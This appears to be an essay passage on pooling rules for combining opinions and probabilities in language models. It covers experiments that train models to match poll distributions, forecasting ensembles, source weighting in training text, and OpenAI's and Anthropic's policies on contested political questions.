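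Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B, a tuned model with about a billion parameters. On questions it hadn't seen, its average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards. Using a single temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the poll results in advance. Training on one topic also improved the match on nearly every other topic. For example, training on politics helped with questions about trust in institutions.

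*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) addresses the gap between what models state and what they answer. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that described a distribution and asked for one draw from it. When a prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the untrained model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Training lowered this to 4.1%, still about eight times the stated rate.

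Their method samples 64 replies to the same prompt and rewards each reply according to how rare its answer is among the other 63:

reward = 2 · (target probability of the answer − its share of the other replies).

If the target for A is 44% and 40 of the 64 replies say A, each of those 40 gets a reward of 2 × (0.44 − 39/63), or about −0.36, where 39/63 is A's share of the other replies. Training makes A less common until its share reaches the target. Giving every reply the same group-wide score wouldn't work, because this type of training subtracts the group's average reward, which would leave every reply with a learning signal of zero.

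Arabi and colleagues measured how much further the model's output was from the target distribution, in total variation distance, than a perfect sampler's would be with the same number of draws. Training on country-level poll results and on draws of coloured balls from an urn removed 80% to 92% of this error on new prompts. It removed 61% to 72% on questions about book preferences, a task the model hadn't trained on. The error still fell by 56% to 69% when the prompts left out the percentages and the model had to infer them from details such as the respondents' country, so the model could do more than copy numbers from the prompt.

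In these methods, whoever supplies the target chooses the pooling rule. The same training would reproduce a geometric pool or a made-up distribution.

The training can also damage other abilities. In Arabi and colleagues' experiments with poll results and urns, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2.1 percentage points. In their separate experiment on standard probability distributions, training with the loss that Jo used lowered the MMLU score by 10 points and the score on a test of following instructions by 23. Arabi and colleagues' own method left both scores nearly unchanged.

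Jo's poll-trained model also scored lower on MMLU. A second model, trained on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, scored higher on MMLU, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and often left the punchline out of its jokes.

A model can also learn a poll's percentages without expressing them in conversation. Training on polls changed how often the model chose A, B, C or D. But when Jo asked it open questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, 100 times each, Jo saw no clear difference from its replies before training.

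## Whether any pooling rule can be defended

A developer who can train a model to follow a particular pooling rule still needs a reason to choose that rule. The developer might want it to track the truth or to represent people fairly, and these aims often require different rules. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can represent people fairly but isn't a good way to track the truth, even when more competent people get more weight.

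*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example in which linear pooling, a weighted average, fails to combine two experts' evidence. The first expert has strong evidence against outcome 1 and gives the three possible outcomes 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The second has equally strong evidence against outcome 2 and gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Together, their evidence nearly rules out everything except outcome 3. Geometric pooling gives outcome 3 a probability of 94.6%, and multiplication gives it 99.8%. Linear pooling gives it 49.98%, however the experts are weighted.

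The figure of 49.98% is accurate as a description of what the two experts think. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which members adopt as their own opinion, from a compromise, which they use only when they speak or act for the group. An average works well as a compromise because nobody has to believe it. It also gives each person a fixed share of influence over every claim, which is a reasonable idea of fairness.

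### When an average tracks the truth

Averaging is exactly right when only one of the sources applies and nobody knows which. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about Cambridge that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a probability of 0.3 for one city and 0.8 for the other, and both readings are equally likely, its overall probability is 0.55. The same reasoning applies if one of two sources is informed and the other is guessing, with each source weighted by the probability that it is the informed one.

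This is a truth-based argument for linear pooling, so Dietrich and List's conclusion doesn't hold for every use of an average. But the two Cambridge probabilities don't really conflict, because they are about different cities. When people disagree about the same city, each may have evidence the other lacks. The weights must also change as one learns which source applies, so the argument doesn't support linear pooling with fixed weights.

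Linear pooling also limits the damage from an overconfident source that nearly rules out the true answer. With two equally weighted sources, it always gives the true answer at least half the probability that the better source gave it, while geometric pooling has no such guarantee. Neyman and Roughgarden show that without restrictions on the experts, no method of learning weights for geometric pooling can guarantee results close to those of the best weights. Their method assumes that the experts are calibrated, meaning that events they consider 10% likely happen 10% of the time, and there is little reason to expect this of people arguing online.

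Even someone who cares only about accuracy has to decide how to measure it. Neyman and Roughgarden match each scoring method with the pooling rule that guarantees the largest improvement over trusting a randomly chosen expert. That rule is geometric pooling for the logarithmic loss used in text prediction, and linear pooling for the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes.

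The two camps that disagree about A, B and C illustrate both guarantees. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the geometric pool's logarithmic loss is 0.346 lower than the camps' weighted average, and the linear pool's Brier score is 0.152 lower, whichever answer is true. No other forecast can guarantee a larger improvement. Such a forecast would have to beat the pool on every answer, so it would also have a better expected score under the pool's own probabilities. This is impossible because, under both scores, forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. However, the guarantees only compare the pool with a randomly chosen expert, which is a low standard.

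A more ambitious approach, supra-Bayesian pooling, treats people's opinions as data. As Dietrich and List describe it, an imaginary observer learns what everyone thinks and works out how likely the claim is given those opinions. The result might be an average, a product or something else, depending on how the observer thinks the opinions arose. This may be the only rational method from a strictly Bayesian point of view. But it requires a probability for every possible combination of opinions under every possible answer, and Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find these probabilities or agree on them.

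### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues show how much the correct answer depends on where the numbers came from. In their examples, reports of 0.3 and 0.8 combine to values from 0.55 to 0.86, and each value is exactly right in some situation.

| Situation | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reports describe two equally likely readings of a question | Average | 0.55 |
| Two sources have independent evidence, but both report log-odds twice as large as it justifies | Geometric | 0.57 |
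| Two sources have independent evidence and started from 0.5 | Multiplicative | 0.63 |
| Two programs attempt a task, and the better one solves everything the other does | Maximum | 0.80 |
| Two programs attempt a task, and their failures are independent | 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.86 |

In the last two rows, the reports are chances of success, and the result is the chance that at least one program succeeds. Only the first three rows are about pooling opinions on a single claim.

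To measure the loss from using the wrong rule, the team simulated these situations with an imaginary bettor who splits all their money between yes and no on each question, in proportion to the pooled probability and at even odds. With 100 euros and a pooled probability of 0.8, the bettor puts 80 on yes and 20 on no, and ends up with 160 if the answer is yes or 40 if it is no. The loss is how much more slowly the bettor's money grows than it would with the correct probability, measured in bits per bet, where one bit is a factor of two.

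| Situation | Average | Geometric | Multiplicative | Always using 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible readings | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.382 |

Small losses on each bet compound, so a bettor who averages independent evidence has 54% as much money as the ideal bettor after ten bets and about 1/478 as much after 100. When the reports describe two readings of a question, multiplying them is worse than ignoring them and using a probability of 0.5 every time.

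Geometric pooling has the lowest worst-case loss of the three rules in this table, at 0.070. That makes it a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which situation applies, although different simulated reports could change the ranking.

The choice of rule doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know which side is more likely, since all three rules agree at a threshold of one half. The rules can lead to different decisions when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Tammet and colleagues consider a system that can send a possibly faulty answer to a human reviewer, with a loss of 0.2 for a review and 1 for releasing a fault. With independent evidence, a mismatched rule raised the avoidable loss per answer from 0.165 to 0.182.

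### Evidence from forecasting

Forecasts are the best real-world test of whether a pooling rule tracks the truth, because events eventually show who was right. Neyman and Roughgarden cite earlier studies in which geometric pooling did very well on real data. Tammet and colleagues cite others in which averaging the log-odds and then multiplying by a factor above one, which pushes the forecast away from 50%, improved the results. If two forecasters share some but not all of their evidence, a factor between one (geometric pooling) and two (multiplicative pooling) makes sense.

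The results for language models are less favourable to log-odds pooling. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the combined forecasts of two models could match those of a stronger model. They used 70 models and questions from ForecastBench, a continuing test of predictions about real events. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each made up of models that had answered the same questions, and compared 1,121 pairs with the strongest model in their group.

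| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned coefficients | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds, learned coefficients | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple average | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Geometric, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |

With learned coefficients, the linear method produced at least one successful pair in 11 of the 16 groups, and the log-odds method did so in eight. These counts overstate how well both methods work, because the team searched about 70 pairs per group for the best one using the same questions it used to judge success.

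The learned linear method also differs from ordinary linear pooling because its coefficients needn't add up to one. If they add up to 0.8 and both models forecast 0.3, the combined forecast is 0.24. The method can therefore correct forecasts that are generally too high, as well as give one model more weight than the other. Comparing averaging and geometric pooling with equal weights is fairer, and the difference there is small. It even reverses in the share of pairs that came within 5% of the strongest model's score, which was 30.8% for the simple average and 33.5% for geometric pooling. Peng and colleagues also judged accuracy by the Brier score, the measure that favours linear pooling in Neyman and Roughgarden's theory.

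Fitting the coefficients to past results made a bigger difference than the choice between probabilities and log-odds. Adding more models helped less. The learned linear method succeeded in 12 groups with three models and in 11 with four or five. Peng and colleagues cite a study that found that leading models' forecasts are highly correlated, so a somewhat weaker model that makes different mistakes can be more useful than another strong one.

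### Why training text is neither a panel nor a poll

Forecasters can be weighted by their past results, but text prediction weights sources by how much they wrote. The amount written is a poor guide to the truth because writers copy one another. Suppose a news agency reports that a claim is true, nine sites copy the report, and one independent reporter writes that the claim is false. Both original reports are 80% reliable, and the claim had a 50% probability before either appeared. The two reports balance each other, so the probability should still be 50%. Averaging over the 11 articles gives 75%, geometric pooling gives 76%, and multiplying gives more than 99.999%.

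Removing exact copies would fix this example, but most shared evidence is harder to recognise. Two journalists may interview the same official and then each do their own research. Tammet and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which each source had one shared observation and one private one. The best single adjustment to the log-odds still lost 0.044 bits per bet, because the right correction depended on what the sources had observed each time. A model trained on text would have to work out where each claim came from, and a claim's share of the text doesn't show that.

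Weighting opinions by their share of the text doesn't represent people fairly either. Counting each author once would correct for prolific writers, but no weighting can recover the opinions of people who never publish. So the weights that text prediction gives its sources have no good justification on either standard.

### Equal weight or expertise

Giving everyone equal weight is the simplest form of fair representation, and nobody has to prove that they deserve a say. It is hard to defend on factual questions, where a guess gets as much weight as years of research. Supporters can reply that equal weight is meant for questions about what people want, not for factual questions such as whether two drugs interact. They still have to say which people count. If everyone in the world had equal weight, India and China would together get more than a third of the total, which may not be what someone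 asking about local school policy has in mind. The best solution is for the model to name the population whose views it reports.

Weighting by expertise has the strongest evidence behind it where there are results to learn from, as in forecasting. Elsewhere, someone has to decide who the experts are, and that person gains a lot of influence over the answer. Experts may also share the same mistakes because they learned from the same textbooks. Letting sources set their own weights through wagers is one way to avoid appointing experts. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes a platform where each model submits a forecast and a wager, and the wagers become the weights in a linear or geometric pool. This method still needs questions whose answers eventually become known, so it wouldn't help with a question such as whether eating meat is ethical.

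### A compromise, a majority or a range

A compromise answer can be acceptable to people who would reject each other's first choice. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a related standard, under which as many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective. The paper argues that accuracy is not enough, because an answer can contain only true facts and still mislead.

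A compromise between two views can be worse than either. If half a town wants a bridge and the other half doesn't, building half a bridge satisfies nobody. On a factual question, the midpoint between a well-supported claim and a baseless one is less accurate than the well-supported claim, and people can move the midpoint by taking a more extreme position. A defender of compromise can reply that including a perspective doesn't require agreeing with it. One can explain fairly why people believe something and then say that the evidence is against it, though some of those people may not consider this fair. Compromise is easier to defend when a group has to act together and the options come in degrees, such as the size of a budget.

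Condorcet's jury theorem can justify choosing the majority answer because it is likely to be right. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat the same article, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. This happened when Karouzos and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated answers to questions about popular misconceptions, and every model became less accurate.

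Majority rule is fairest when people who lose one vote may win the next. If a chatbot always gives its millions of users the majority's answer to a question, the same minority loses every time. The minority has no right to have its answer presented as the correct one, but that doesn't give the majority such a right, because a chatbot often doesn't need to choose between them.

A language model can report the range of views, or a range of probabilities, instead of pooling them. This shows disagreement that a single number would hide, but it still involves some choice about weights, because someone has to decide which views to include, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. If the model includes every view, a single baseless extreme view can make the range too wide to be useful. A better report would also give each view's approximate support and the evidence for it, so that readers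 could apply their own weights. Some people need a decision, though, and a patient who asks about a dose may be no better off with a list of opinions.

### A fact, a forecast, a policy and a moral question

For a disputed fact, such as whether two drugs interact, the model should aim for the correct answer. If it has several independent studies, it should combine their evidence by multiplying odds, correct for the shared starting probability, and count copied results once. It should weight each study by its reliability, regardless of its citation count. If the model can't tell how the studies are related, no exact rule is available, and it should report a less certain answer. Geometric pooling is a sensible fallback when overlap is likely. Tammet and colleagues describe two test runs in which a system failed 12 of 20 tasks and 18 of 20. Geometric pooling treats these like one run with 15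 failures in 20, while multiplication treats them like 30 in 40, which is too confident if the runs used some of the same tasks.

For a forecast, such as whether inflation will exceed 3% next year, a developer can use past accuracy to choose both the pooling rule and the weights. Neither linear nor log-odds pooling outperforms the other often enough to be the default for every set of forecasters. The developer should test both on questions that weren't used to fit the weights, using the score that matters for the decision.

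A policy question usually combines facts and values. Whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre depends on how much traffic the charge would prevent, which is a forecast, and on how much people mind paying. If the user asks what residents think, the model should report a poll that weights residents equally. If the user asks what to do, the model can pool the forecasts and leave the values to the user, for example by explaining that the charge looks better to someone who cares most about clean air than to someone who worries about workers with long commutes. A council has to settle on one policy, and if it pools its members' beliefs and values separately, it can reject a plan that all of them want. A chatbot helping one person can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to pool values.

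Moral questions are the hardest because people disagree about the standard for judging answers. If there are moral truths, expertise could matter, but no later event will show who was right about eating meat, so nobody can use past results to decide how much weight each person's view deserves. If there are no moral truths, pooling can only aim to represent people's views fairly. A poll is a fair summary of opinion, but it doesn't answer someone who asks whether eating meat is wrong. It seems most defensible for a model to explain the main positions and the best arguments for them.

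No rule that takes only opinions as input can correct an error that nearly all of its sources share. In many societies that practised slavery, a fair summary of published opinions would have made it look acceptable. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, but their agreement isn't what makes it wrong. A developer who wants a model to reject slavery for the right reasons therefore has to rely on moral arguments as well as pooling.

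### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published statements on contested political questions come closest to the rule of reporting the range of views. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that ChatGPT should be objective by default and, on topics with competing political, cultural or ideological viewpoints, should aim to help users explore several perspectives instead of giving a single answer. Anthropic's published list of traits for Claude includes avoiding "strong partisan stances" on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree, and explaining different perspectives instead of defending only liberal or conservative positions.

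These aims still involve weights. Deciding which issues reasonable people can disagree about determines where the model may give a single answer. Even-handedness can also mean equal weight per side or equal weight per person. If 80% of people hold one view and 20% hold another, equal weight per side gives both views the same space, while equal weight per person gives the majority view four times as much. Equal weight per side protects minorities, but it also lets whoever defines the sides influence the answer. If the majority splits into two camps with slightly different reasons, it could get two thirds of the space instead of half, even though nobody has changed their mind about the issue.

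The rules come from longer documents that the companies use to shape their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, so repeating the user's view isn't enough for factual claims. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as playing a crucial role in training and directly shaping Claude's behaviour.

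OpenAI has also asked the public what its rules should be. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to review model behaviour on value-sensitive topics. Where their preferences differed from the Model Spec, OpenAI changed or clarified some of its rules but declined other changes for practical reasons. This process did not give the world's people equal weight. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. The public's views were also only advisory, because OpenAI kept the final decision.

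In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the reasons for them. For contested questions, that could include telling users whose views an answer represents and how the model weighed them. Du's experiments with group recommendations suggest that models rarely do this unprompted.
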